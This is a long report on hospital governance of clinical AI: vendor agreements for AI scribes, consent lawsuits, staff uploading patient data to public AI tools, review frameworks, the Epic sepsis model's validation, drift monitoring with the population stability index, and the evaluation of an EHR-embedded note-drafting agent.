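| De-identified data | The vendor needs permission in the agreement to de-identify records for its own use | Whether it may do so, by which method, and whether it may sell the result |
| Subcontractors | They must accept the same restrictions as the vendor | Which companies receive the data, and how much notice the vendor gives of a change |
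| Audit | The vendor must open its records to HHS | The hospital's own right to inspect deletion logs and security tests |
| Breach notice | Without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovery | A shorter limit, such as three days |
| Return or deletion | At the end of the contract, if feasible | Whether deletion reaches backups and subcontractors' copies |

*The Rise of AI Scribes*, by the Canadian law firm Aird & Berlis, recommends similar checks. It also suggests asking where the vendor stores the data and whether the vendor destroys the audio once it has a transcript.

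How long a vendor keeps recordings largely determines how much a breach can expose. Suppose a hospital's clinicians record 3,000 consultations each working day. If the vendor deletes the audio after two working days, it holds about 6,000 recordings at any time. If it keeps the audio for 30 days (about 21 working days), it holds about 63,000. Keeping it for a year brings the total to about 750,000, though the notes are the same in all three cases.

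Before the first consultation, the hospital needs to settle whether the vendor may train on patient data, because deleting the data later cannot undo the training. Vendors have a reasonable case for wanting the data. An AI scribe that gets drug names wrong or transcribes some accents poorly could improve if trained on drafts that clinicians have corrected, and every hospital using it would benefit. But a patient who agrees to a recording so that the note is accurate has not agreed to help build a product. The hospital could limit training to consultations where the patient has given separate permission.

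A vendor may instead offer to de-identify the recordings, but afterwards only the contract limits what the vendor does with the data. Patients may also find it hard to challenge such sharing. *From Algorithm to Exam Room*, an article in a New York health law journal, describes a case in which a hospital gave Google de-identified records. The plaintiff argued that Google could identify patients by combining the records with data from its search, email and maps services. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the case because the plaintiff had not shown an injury or any step by Google to identify anyone.

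European and British law gives hospitals a stronger starting position on some of these terms. Under the GDPR, a company that processes data on a hospital's behalf must allow the hospital to audit it and must get the hospital's authorisation before bringing in a subcontractor. A general authorisation is enough, however. The company then only has to notify the hospital of new subcontractors so that it can object, and this right is of little use to a hospital that never reads the notices.

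### Disputes over recorded consultations

A contract between a hospital and its vendor does not establish what the patient agreed to. Several US lawsuits concern this gap, all involving the scribe company Abridge. *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent* (de Marco, 2025) reports on a San Diego lawsuit alleging that Sharp recorded patients without telling them and then documented consent they had not given. If this is true, the hospital's records would have wrongly shown full compliance.

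In April 2026, patients sued two other Californian organisations, Sutter Health and MemorialCare. In *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial*, Washington, Gueretta and Matulic (2026) object to the recording of conversations and their transmission to outside systems. TechTarget notes that the claim relies on a California rule requiring everyone in a confidential conversation to consent to its recording. A hospital could therefore satisfy HIPAA's contract requirement and still break state law. In *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office*, O'Brien (2026) reports a similar suit involving Allegheny Health Network under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law.

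The suit against Dayton Children's Hospital also concerns model training. The plaintiffs allege that the hospital sometimes left out details about it when asking parents for consent, and the lead plaintiff claims not to have known that the scribe was on. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations, according to Van Alstin.

These are allegations, and Abridge may appear in all of them only because many hospitals use it. Still, courts may be willing to hear such claims. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let part of a case against the transcription company Otter.ai proceed, including claims of real-time interception and third-party eavesdropping, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026). That case concerns online meetings in general, not healthcare.

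### Tools that staff adopt themselves

When staff use an unapproved tool, the hospital usually has no contract with the company that receives the data. In a December 2025 Wolters Kluwer survey of 256 healthcare providers and 262 administrators, 40% of respondents had come across an unauthorised AI tool at work and nearly 20% had used one. Wolters Kluwer sells clinical reference software with AI features and recommends such tools, so it benefits from concern about the alternatives. But respondents had little reason to claim falsely that they had used unauthorised tools, and the true share of users may be higher.

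Incidents that came to light in 2026 show staff using these tools for ordinary work. An employee at Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore uploaded a spreadsheet to a public AI tool, and the hospital notified 3,182 patients (Diaz, *Johns Hopkins alerts 3,182 patients after worker uploads data*, 2026). The file included names, treatment dates, record numbers and medications, according to the local news report *Johns Hopkins Bayview Reports Data Breach Affecting More Than 3,100 Patients* (2026). After an internal review found the upload, the hospital told the employee to delete the file and the conversation, and asked the AI company to delete its copy. The hospital could do little more than ask because it had no business associate agreement with the company, which would have let it insist on its terms for deletion.

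People working on radiology research at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York entered patient data into AI tools against the institution's policy. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) reports that the data included record numbers, dates and diagnoses but no names or addresses. Leaving out names reduced the risk, but record numbers and exact dates are on HIPAA's list of identifiers, so the data did not meet the Safe Harbor standard. According to *AI工具潛藏醫療隱私危機 美醫療單位員工違規上傳病患資料* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of reporting by The HIPAA Journal, the uploads took place between 10 and 20 June and Weill Cornell discovered them on 6 September, eleven weeks after the last one. Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted and found no sign of misuse.

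葉 also describes an employee at a mental health facility in Washington State who repeatedly used a personal ChatGPT account to draft case summaries containing names, diagnoses and medications. The state notified 12 families. A similar incident at Western State Hospital affected four patients. Both incidents were small, but a psychiatric case summary can reveal far more about a person than a spreadsheet row.

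Scassa's *Agentic AI transcription tool triggers health information data breach* describes a case in Ontario in which patient data reached an AI tool without anyone at the hospital opening one. A liver specialist who had left more than a year earlier was still on the invitation list for online case discussions. In September 2024 the doctor installed Otter.ai and gave it access to a digital calendar. The software then joined a discussion of seven patients that the doctor did not attend, and emailed a summary with a link to the transcript to all 65 people on the invitation.

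The hospital had not approved Otter.ai, according to the law firm Carters' *Provincial Regulator Weighs in on AI Transcription Tools After Hospital Privacy Breach* (2026). A ban would have had little effect on a doctor who no longer worked there, but removing them from the list or checking who had joined the call would have prevented the breach. The hospital reported the breach in December 2024, and the provincial regulator set out its response in a letter ten months later (Information and Privacy Commissioner of Ontario's *IPC response to hospital privacy breach involving an AI scribes tool* (2025)).

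### The Paubox survey

Staff can now also build tools of their own, because AI coding assistants let people with little programming experience write scripts and connect systems. Paubox, a company that sells HIPAA-compliant email, surveyed 151 healthcare leaders about this. Pogorelec (2026), in *Healthcare can't govern the AI tools it hasn't found yet*, reports three results that seem hard to reconcile:

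- Nearly nine in ten said that code written with AI and touching patient data always or usually gets a security or compliance review before launch.
- Seven in ten had found an AI-built tool handling patient data without the knowledge of IT or security.
- Half had an implemented written policy on AI coding assistants.

The first two figures add up to almost 160%, so almost 60% of the leaders, at minimum, must have reported both regular review and a hidden tool. Both answers can be true, because reviewers see only the code that someone submits. For example, a leader whose team checks every submission could answer "always" and later find a script that a ward manager never submitted.

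An organisation with just one hidden tool also counts among the seven in ten. If an organisation builds 20 tools in a year and each has a 5% chance of bypassing review, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A high share of organisations could therefore have a hidden tool even if nearly all code is reviewed. Equally, much more code could be going unreviewed, because the survey counts only the tools that leaders have found.

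The policy figure is also consistent, because a security team can routinely review code without a written policy. By the same arithmetic, nearly four in ten of the leaders, at a minimum, must have reported regular review but no implemented policy. Informal review works for professional developers, who know where to send their code, but other staff may not know about it. Paubox's *The 2026 benchmark for building with AI in healthcare* (2026), which appears to use the same survey, found that clinical staff were building with coding assistants at 38% of organisations and operations or administrative staff at 53%.

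Review before launch also comes too late to stop some disclosures. Ninety-three percent of the leaders said real patient information reaches the coding assistants at least some of the time while people build, test or fix a tool. The assistant's vendor then has the data before there is a finished tool to review. The same share said they had trained at least some staff in safe use.

The sample limits how far these results apply. Paubox surveyed only organisations that already used AI coding assistants, and 63% of respondents came from hospitals or health systems. The stated eight-point margin of error does not correct for who chose to answer. Paubox also has a commercial interest in the findings, since its report recommends Paubox products for sending patient data from AI tools, and the contrast between confident review and hidden tools helps promote them. The hidden-tool figure is still more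 believable than the review figure, because leaders gain nothing by admitting they missed a tool but look better if they say they review everything.

### Bans, blocks and approved alternatives

A ban is easy to issue and gives the hospital grounds to act when someone breaks it. The incidents at Johns Hopkins and Weill Cornell show that staff do not always obey, though nobody can count the uploads that their rules prevented. Rules probably work better when they are specific. According to *AI governance has to follow the work* (Josephson, 2026), Surescripts, which runs a US electronic prescribing network, tells employees which models they may use, for which purposes and in which environments. Employees can follow such rules more easily than an instruction to use AI responsibly.

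Hospitals can block unapproved tools instead of relying on staff to remember a rule. Monument Health, which operates in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked the medical search tool OpenEvidence after finding that a physician had entered information from more than 100 patient records. The chief information officer then faced objections (ICT&health, *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns*, 2026). Between January 2024 and June 2026, 952,008 US clinicians submitted 271 million queries to OpenEvidence. The study behind those figures did not establish whether the answers were accurate or helped patients, so it is unclear what a hospital loses by blocking the tool. A network block also leaves doctors free to use the tool on their own phones, where the hospital can no longer see what they enter.

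Other hospitals have built such tools into their EHRs, on the theory that staff will use an approved tool if it is good enough. Louis Jeansonne, chief medical information officer at Ochsner Health in Louisiana, said, "As long as you provide an effective solution, people will use it" (Lubell, in *AI is moving fast. Health systems need guardrails*). City of Hope, a Californian cancer centre, aims to bring 80% to 90% of one-off AI use onto an approved platform. Its AI chief, Nasim Eftekhari, warned that the approved tool must be "as good or better" than the one staff already like.

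There is some evidence for that warning. At the Los Angeles meeting, most attendees raised their hands to say their organisation had an approved AI tool. Almost everybody then admitted they preferred a different one in private life and would be tempted to use it at work if they could get away with it, according to DHInsights. A show of hands among executives and sponsors is weak evidence about nurses and doctors, but it suggests that having an approved tool is not enough. The reasons people gave Wolters Kluwer also suggest this. Among experienced staff who had used unapproved tools, 42% wanted to work faster and 23% found that the tools worked better than approved ones. Another 29% were curious or experimenting, and a better official product might not stop them.

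Developers can build a form or test a data feed with synthetic data, which are invented records with the same structure as real ones, and a leak would then expose no patient. Paubox recommends requiring synthetic data for testing and enforcing the rule within the coding tools, because training alone has not kept real data out. Medcurity's *AI Coding Assistants and HIPAA*, from another company that sells compliance services, also suggests automatic scans for patient information in code. Neither source measures how many disclosures these steps prevent. Synthetic records may lack the unusual entry that made a program fail, so developers also need a secure place to examine the real one. Synthetic records also don't help an employee who wants a summary of an actual patient's case.

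For that employee, the most promising response seems to be to provide an approved tool that does the job and block the public versions, although none of the evidence compares this with the other responses. A hospital could start by counting connections from its network to public AI services before and after it introduces the approved tool. However, a drop might only mean that staff had switched to their phones.

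## Committees, local testing and monitoring

The rules on permission, data quality and vendors define what a hospital's reviewers should ask about an AI tool, but someone still has to weigh the answers, decide whether to approve the tool for staff, and notice if it later gets worse. A governance framework assigns that work to named people and sets out how they do it.

### From a proposal to a decision

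The process starts with an inventory, because a hospital cannot review or switch off a tool it does not know it has. *From Principles to Practice*, a framework for healthcare organisations published in September 2026, includes an inventory template in its supplement, *AI healthcare governance framework*. The template covers the tool's version and vendor, the department that proposed it, its risk class, the decision and any conditions, and the dates of the last and next reviews. It has no field for the data a tool uses or the stewards responsible for that data. Hospitals should add both so that the inventory links to their data lineage.

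An entry for an invented sepsis alert might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Sepsis alert, version 2, supplied with the EHR |
| Owner | Lead physician for acute care |
| Data used, with stewards | Laboratory results (senior biochemist); vital signs (deputy chief nurse) |
| Definition of a case | Sepsis, surveillance definition, version 3 |
| Risk | High, because a missed case can be fatal |
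| Decision | Approved with conditions, 12 January 2026 |
| Conditions | Three months of silent testing; at least 60% of cases caught and one alert in five correct |
| First review | Three months after launch |
| Who can pause it | The owner or the duty medical director |

The owner is responsible for what the tool does to patients and staff, and the stewards for the data. If the alert fails because a laboratory field has changed, the steward repairs the field and the owner decides whether to keep the alert running in the meantime.

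The risk class determines how much scrutiny a tool gets. In the September 2026 framework, a tool is low risk if it has no direct effect on patients, moderate if it informs care but leaves the judgement to a clinician, and high if it acts on its own or supports high-risk decisions. A sepsis alert could be moderate or high risk, and the choice affects how often it is reviewed. The framework suggests reviewing high-risk tools 3, 6 and 12 months after launch and then every year, and moderate-risk tools at 6 and 12 months and then every two years.

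Scaling review to risk is difficult. The same framework uses three screening questions to recommend a full committee review for any tool that handles identifiable or sensitive data, runs on the hospital's systems, or needs the hospital's resources. Nearly every useful hospital tool would meet at least one of these criteria, including one that only reminds patients of appointments, so a committee that followed the advice literally would soon have a backlog. The framework's separate scheme of basic, targeted and full reviews seems more workable.

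The committee also needs the power to reject a tool. The framework allows four outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, a request for revisions, and rejection. Where a hospital has no dedicated AI committee, an existing one may only make a recommendation, and under the framework, the hospital should name the body that makes the final decision. A rejection has little force if a department can still buy the tool from its own budget, but much more if the IT department will not connect a tool to patient records without the committee's approval.

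Data rules often start to affect a tool through the conditions a committee sets. The committee might forbid the vendor to train on the hospital's records, or delay the launch until the laboratory's steward has confirmed the units of each test. It should also name someone who can pause the tool immediately, because a committee that meets once a month cannot stop a faulty alert between meetings.

### What published frameworks require

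*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* (Alami, Pozelli Sabio and colleagues, 2026) reviews publications up to March 2026 and identifies 19 AI governance frameworks for health systems. All 19 call for a multidisciplinary body, and 18 include validation or evaluation. They differ so much on who should do what that the reviewers could not summarise the responsibilities.

Seventeen of the 19 cover data governance, but mostly in the sense of protecting data. Fourteen deal with security, 11 with consent and only six with data quality. None of the eight international and national frameworks addresses data quality.

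*Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* (Hussein, Zink and colleagues, 2026) aims to make such advice usable for hospitals with fewer resources. It reviews published frameworks (29 according to its results, 35 according to its abstract) and presents a five-level scale, the Healthcare AI Governance Readiness Assessment (HAIRA). One of the frameworks was already in use at Duke University Health System in North Carolina. Another came from the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), an industry group.

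| Framework | Main requirements | What it covers on data | Evidence from use |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAIRA | Minimum standards in seven areas, from organisational structure to monitoring | Representative training data; "comprehensive data governance" among the resources for level 4 | None reported |
| September 2026 framework | Oversight suited to the organisation's digital capacity, a review form, a register and scheduled reviews | Origin of the data, missing patients and values, how outcomes are recorded, reuse by the developer | Workshops and trials on example tools |
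| Joint Commission and CHAI | Multidisciplinary team, management by risk, accountability and continuous monitoring | Data protection and openness with patients | None reported in the review |
| Duke | Checkpoints during development and use, with review scaled to risk | Data quality | Governed 52 models when its developers described it |

HAIRA rates a hospital by its weakest area. To reach level 3, a hospital needs a named body with decision rights, documented validation that includes checks on patient subgroups, and live monitoring with a way to report incidents. A hospital with an excellent committee and thorough tests but no monitoring stays at level 2. This is sensible because a system that passed its tests can later develop a fault that harms patients.

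HAIRA's scale is less clear about what a hospital needs before it uses AI on patients. Its table of levels describes level 2 as the ideal minimum for organisations with deployed AI, but a worked example labels level 3 "production deployment". The scale also places comprehensive data governance surprisingly late, listing it as a resource for major academic centres. A level 3 hospital has to validate its models, and it cannot do that properly without agreed definitions and reliable timestamps. The late placement could encourage a community hospital to postpone data governance work that its tests depend on.

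The September 2026 framework is much more specific about data. Its form includes questions about how the patients in the training data differ from the hospital's own, and whether the developer used a convenient substitute for the true outcome. Its example is a tool that identifies sepsis from discharge codes. A committee that read the answer would know to ask what those codes miss. The drawback is that the form has more than 70 numbered items. The framework recommends showing applicants only the questions relevant to their tool, which would help if a hospital has someone to set that up.

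Smaller organisations can add AI review to work they already do. The framework lets them divide the form among existing committees, with one coordinator to follow up on the answers. *AI Governance in Health Information Practice* (2026) similarly proposes building on HIPAA compliance programmes, which already have written policies, designated leaders, training, audits and corrective action. This saves money and avoids a second bureaucracy. However, compliance staff are used to checking whether a use of data is permitted, and may need clinical help to judge whether a model works well. A Canadian hospital described in *Building Practical AI Governance in Healthcare* set up a separate AI committee but placed it under its digital health committee, and refined its policies by applying them to real cases.

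Outside pressure may lead more hospitals to adopt a framework. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Coalition for Health AI unveils governance playbooks for responsible AI adoption*, the Joint Commission planned to offer voluntary AI certification in 2026, and CHAI's playbooks explain how to achieve it. Certification would give a hospital board a concrete goal, but a certified hospital could still run a tool that performs poorly on its own patients.

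There is very little evidence on whether these frameworks work. *Governance for safe and responsible AI in healthcare organisations*, a review of 77 frameworks for acute care, found that nobody had evaluated any of them for effectiveness. Only 15 included an oversight mechanism such as a committee. Alami and colleagues gave 17 of the 19 frameworks they assessed a score of three or lower out of seven for how well they dealt with practical matters such as feasibility and resources. *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a brief from the New South Wales health service, warns that many recommended safeguards are theoretical. Hussein and colleagues recommend randomised trials of governance itself. These would be difficult but possible, since a large hospital group could introduce a new review process at some sites before others.

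The case for local testing does not depend on any particular framework, because there is direct evidence of what happens without it.

### The Epic sepsis model in outside tests

Hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted the first version of Epic's sepsis model when University of Michigan researchers published a test of it in 2021. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covered 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The stays ran from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021).

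The model scored 0.63 for discrimination, its ability to rank stays with sepsis above stays without it, where 0.5 is chance. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, it identified a third of the patients with sepsis. About 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the findings. Much of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but had defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A hospital that saw only Epic's figure would not have known that it measured something different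 from what its doctors cared about.

Another problem was that version 1 of the model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. Wong and colleagues list this as one possible reason for its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a score that rises after the order may look accurate in old records without giving the doctor any new information.

Some hospitals got different results from Michigan's. Outside tests of version 1 produced discrimination scores from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, within one network of nine hospitals, the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. A good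 result at one hospital was therefore weak evidence that the model would work well at another, even in the same group.

Epic released version 2 of its sepsis model in November 2022. It is trained on each hospital's own records and uses the clinical Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four health systems and found discrimination between 0.82 and 0.92. This time the results supported Epic's own figures, which were 0.83 to 0.86. The old model, running in the background on the same patients, scored between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new one did better on every measure at every site.

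Even so, the new version creates very different amounts of work in different places. The researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases. The following figures, calculated from their results, show what that means for 1,000 encounters at the sites with the lowest and highest discrimination:

| | University of Michigan | MetroHealth, Cleveland |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 41 | 18 |
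| Cases the model catches | 25 | 11 |
| Patients it flags | about 190 | about 54 |
| Share of flagged patients with sepsis | 13% | 20% |

A hospital like Michigan that planned its staffing from MetroHealth's results would get more than three times as many flagged patients as it expected.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there. Doctors may not have needed a warning for someone who arrived obviously ill, but a committee should know which patients a headline figure covers.

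Results also change with the unit of analysis. Wong and colleagues counted each hospital stay as one case in their main figures, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When they instead checked whether sepsis followed within 12 hours of each score above the threshold, it did so for only one in every 21 to 35 of those scores. A vendor could truthfully advertise the figures for whole stays even if nurses' experience was closer to the figures for individual scores.

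### Silent testing and a limited launch

A hospital can begin testing a tool locally on old records, which is quick but hides problems such as late data. A silent test, in which the tool runs on current patients but staff cannot see the results, is better. Three of the frameworks that Alami and colleagues reviewed recommend this. The silent test shows whether the data feed works and how often the tool would alert staff. It also prevents the tool's alerts from influencing the outcomes the hospital uses to judge it.

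The committee should set its pass mark before it sees any results. Otherwise, people who have spent a year on a project will find reasons to accept a disappointing figure. The test also needs enough cases to give a precise success rate. If 2% of admissions involve sepsis, a silent test on 2,000 admissions would include only 40 cases, which is too few. A small hospital may have to run the test for longer or pool its results with those of similar hospitals, using the same definition of a case.

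The hospital can launch the alert on one or two wards to learn what staff do with it, which a silent test cannot show. It can record how often nurses respond, how long they take and what they stop doing to make time. Wong and colleagues simulated a rule that silenced further alerts for eight hours after the first. The rule greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of those that remained were false. The owner may find that the ward needs a second check by a nurse, or that the alert is not worth the interruptions.

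Note-drafting tools need a different test. Clinicians can compare a sample of drafts with the recordings and count omissions, invented details and remarks credited to the wrong speaker. The sample should include patients with strong accents and consultations where interpreters or relatives are present, because a tool that works well for one patient speaking clearly may fail in these cases.

### Measuring drift

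A tool that passes its local test can still get worse. Hussein and colleagues distinguish changes in the inputs, changes in how the inputs relate to the outcome, and changes in the outcome itself. In the invented hospital, wider use of lactate tests would change an input. A new treatment that made high lactate less dangerous would change how lactate relates to the outcome. A stricter definition of sepsis would change what counts as the outcome.

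Analysts often monitor inputs with the population stability index. They divide a measurement into ranges, called bins, and compare the share of patients in each bin then and now. If *e* is the old share and *a* is the new one, the index is the sum over all bins of

(*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If a bin's share grows, both factors are positive, and if it shrinks, both are negative. The product is positive either way, so a rise in one bin cannot cancel a fall in another.

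Suppose 30% of admissions had a lactate test when the hospital trained its model. The emergency department then starts ordering the test more freely, and the share rises to 50%.

| Bin | Old share (*e*) | New share (*a*) | *a* − *e* | ln(*a*/*e*) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lactate test | 0.70 | 0.50 | −0.20 | −0.336 | 0.067 |
| Lactate test | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.511 | 0.102 |
| Total | | | | | 0.169 |

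The index is about 0.17, which is a moderate change by a common convention from credit scoring. Under that convention, a value below 0.1 means little change and a value above 0.25 means a large one. These limits have no clinical basis, but 0.17 is a reason to ask the laboratory's steward what happened, especially if the model treats a test order as a sign of concern.

The index cannot detect a change in how the inputs relate to patients' outcomes. Suppose the alert flags 10% of patients both before and after a change in treatment, but the share of flagged patients who have sepsis falls from 25% to 12%. If the distribution of scores stays the same, the index is zero, even though a flagged patient is now about half as likely to have sepsis.

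The index also misses changes within a bin. If one bin contains every lactate result above 2, the index stays the same when typical results in that bin rise from 3 to 6. Because analysts usually calculate it for one input at a time, it can also miss changes in how inputs occur together. Fever and low blood pressure might each remain as common as before but start occurring in different patients, which would matter a great deal to a sepsis model.

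Small samples cause the opposite problem. With ten bins and 100 patients in each period, chance alone produces an average index of about 0.18. A small ward that applied the usual limits would investigate false alarms most months. It could instead use fewer bins, compare longer periods or work out how much variation to expect by chance.

To find out whether a model still works, the hospital has to compare its scores with what happened to patients. This takes longer, since the hospital cannot yet classify a patient who arrived yesterday if the case definition requires four days of antibiotics. Wong and colleagues point out that the alert may also affect the result by prompting doctors to order cultures and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis they used. The model could then appear more accurate because it changed what doctors did. In their study, the rate of sepsis stayed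 close to its historical level after the new version launched, which makes a large effect less likely.

A sensible routine would be to check data feeds daily, input shares monthly, and scores against outcomes quarterly, including for patient groups with few cases in the original test. The register should record who reads the results, since a dashboard offers no protection if nobody opens it.

### When to withdraw a tool

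The September 2026 framework lists events that should trigger a new review, including a marked fall in accuracy, evidence of bias, an incident linked to the tool, a major update, a significant change at the vendor, and complaints from users. Under the framework, a tool should also have a removal plan before it is approved. This is good advice, because a ward that has relied on an alert for two years may no longer do the manual checks that the alert replaced.

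Numerical limits make it harder to put off a decision, but they need to allow for chance. Suppose the hospital decides to act if its sepsis alert catches fewer than half of the cases in a quarter. If there are 40 cases a quarter and the alert truly catches 60% of cases on average, it would still fall below the limit about 7% of the time by chance. Falling below the limit should therefore trigger an urgent review. But if a fault could directly harm patients, such as results appearing in the wrong person's chart, the owner should switch the tool off at once.

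Hospitals seem slow to replace tools even when a better one exists. By Epic's count, 95 healthcare organisations were using version 2 of its sepsis model in August 2025, and more than 100 still used version 1. Some of those still using version 1 may have tested it and found that it worked well enough on their patients. Dependence on the existing tool also slows replacement. Wong and colleagues wanted to run both versions silently side by side, but could not because the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care.

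### A working system: an AI agent in the EHR

The stability index suits laboratory values and risk scores, but a drafted note has no single number to put into bins. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes how Canvas Medical, a US company that makes EHR software, monitors Hyperscribe, an agent it developed that listens to consultations and updates the patient's chart. Canvas funded the study and employs several of its authors.

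Hyperscribe processes a consultation in short segments as it happens. It transcribes the audio and labels the speakers, then turns the transcript into instructions, such as "add a diagnosis". It fills in the details of each instruction using standard codes and converts it into a command the EHR can carry out. Hyperscribe can use only a fixed set of commands. It receives little of the patient's existing record until the last stage, to keep it from confusing old information with what someone has just said.

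This design creates a kind of data lineage for each entry, so if a diagnosis is wrong, an engineer can check whether the error came from the transcript, the instruction, the details or the command. When audit logging is on, the system keeps the prompts and responses from every stage. These logs contain patient information, so they need their own rules on access and deletion.

Canvas monitors the agent through four channels:

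- Clinicians write scoring guides, called rubrics, that set out what a good note for a particular case should contain.
- Users send comments during or after real consultations.
- Software records delays, errors and failed attempts.
- The company tracks what the models and the testing cost.

Engineers use all four to decide what to change, then test each new version on a fixed set of 823 cases before release. Of these, 736 come from real consultations with 168 patients and 87 are synthetic. Twenty clinicians wrote two rubrics for each case, 1,646 in total. For every case, a clinician picked the best and worst of several notes, and a rubric counted as valid only if a language model using it scored the best note consistently higher than the worst.

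Canvas tested seven versions, generating ten notes per case with each. The median score was 84.0% for the first version and between 83.3% and 83.9% for the next three, which had new prompts, safeguards and data formats. It rose to 94.7% when the company switched to newer language models, and stayed there. Most of the measured improvement seems to have come from better models that Canvas bought from other companies. The testing was useful because it showed that the new models were safe to adopt by this measure and that several months of engineering had barely changed the score.

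User comments led to more specific fixes. One clinician reported that the agent had recorded a patient's account of her father's psychiatric problems as her own. Engineers traced the error to vague instructions in the prompt about who was speaking. They rewrote the prompt to distinguish patients, clinicians and relatives, and switched to a transcription service that recognised speakers better. Users made only two such complaints afterwards. Other clinicians found the treatment plans too short, so the company changed how the agent detects instructions and let users specify the format.

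Some faults would not have appeared in the rubric scores. For example, users had to resume a paused recording before they could stop it, so Canvas redesigned the controls. A hospital that judged the tool only by the quality of its notes would have missed this fault, even though recording a patient for longer than intended is a privacy problem.

The company received 107 comments between September and December 2025. Error reports fell from 78.6% of comments in September to 30.0% in December, while positive remarks rose from 14.3% to 45.0%. Shah and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the process works. The trend is encouraging, but the percentages could come from as few as 14 comments in September and 20 in December. The users were early adopters, and the paper does not report errors per consultation. Dissatisfied clinicians may also have stopped commenting.

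In the experiments, about 6.6% of attempts to produce a note ran into an error, and automatic retries raised the completion rate to 99.6%. A completed note is one that the software produced in the right format, and its contents may still be wrong. The paper also gives contamination between different patients' data, with the cause unclear, as an example of a problem that needs longer investigation. This should matter more to a hospital committee than the median score, but the paper does not report how often it happened or whether Canvas solved it.

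The cost was modest for a software company. Computing came to about $25,000 in total, or roughly $3,600 per version tested, and the clinicians spent 919 hours, including training. A small hospital could not repeat this for every tool it uses, but it could ask vendors for the same kind of evidence and then check a few dozen notes from its own clinics. It would still need that check because Hyperscribe users can customise their prompts, so the version a clinic runs may differ from the one Canvas tested.

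## Why governance is valued but not built

Cost is an obvious explanation for missing governance, since Canvas Medical used 919 hours of clinicians' time to test one product, and the typical US hospital with AI uses it for about nine purposes. Other possible explanations involve who pays, who is in charge, how fast tools arrive, what vendors and laws require, and how survey questions are worded. Nobody has run a study designed to separate these explanations, but they imply that different hospitals should lack governance, and existing data can test some of them.

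### Money and staff

Governance takes skilled people's time and brings in no income of its own. Much of the cost is also fixed, since a policy on consultation recordings takes about as long to write for a hospital with 40 beds as for one with 900. If money is the main obstacle, we would expect small and poorly funded hospitals to have the least governance.

Hospital leaders said they lacked resources for data governance well before the present wave of AI. In Dimensional Insight's 2017 survey of 104 technology leaders, 70% said this had stalled governance, according to Pennic (2017), in *Survey*. Among those who had already introduced it, 57% called limited resources their biggest challenge. Becker's Hospital Review's *56% of hospital CIOs, CMIOs struggle with data governance, survey finds* instead applies the 70% to hospitals that already had governance, so it is unclear which group the figure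 describes. In both accounts, a lack of resources was the most cited obstacle, ahead of uneven support from leadership (50%) and disagreement over how to define measures (49%).

More recent figures come from the survey of 182 hospital leaders by Black Book Research, a market research firm, in October and November 2025. The median of 4.2% for AI governance and safety was a share of combined 2026 budgets for IT, quality and safety, and Black Book Research's *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates* breaks it down by size:

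| Organisation | Respondents | Median budget share | Highly confident of producing a full AI audit trail in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 facilities | 74 | 2.3% | 15% |
| 3–9 facilities | 71 | 4.5% | 21% |
| 10 or more facilities, or academic | 37 | 6.8% | 34% |

The pattern fits the resource explanation. Governance has fixed costs, so a small hospital should need to spend a larger share of its budget on it than a big one to get the same result, yet it spends a smaller share. But money does not seem to be enough, since two-thirds of the largest organisations were not highly confident either. Across the whole sample, 29% had implemented and enforced policies on listing models, tracing data and signing off decisions, and another 48% were still drafting them.

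Black Book calls this underinvestment but doesn't estimate what adequate governance would cost. At 6.8%, a large system with a combined budget of $200 million would spend $13.6 million a year on governance, which could pay for a large department. A small hospital with a $5 million budget would spend $115,000 at 2.3%, perhaps enough for one specialist. The firm's press release also gives no response rate, so the figures are more useful for comparing hospitals of different sizes than for estimating national levels.

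Healthcare organisations can be shorter of staff than of money. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* reports from interviews in European hospitals that one motivated doctor often drove the purchase of an AI tool but lacked the time or technical knowledge to manage the whole process. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of published studies, lists staff turnover as another obstacle but cautions that the studies do not establish cause and effect.

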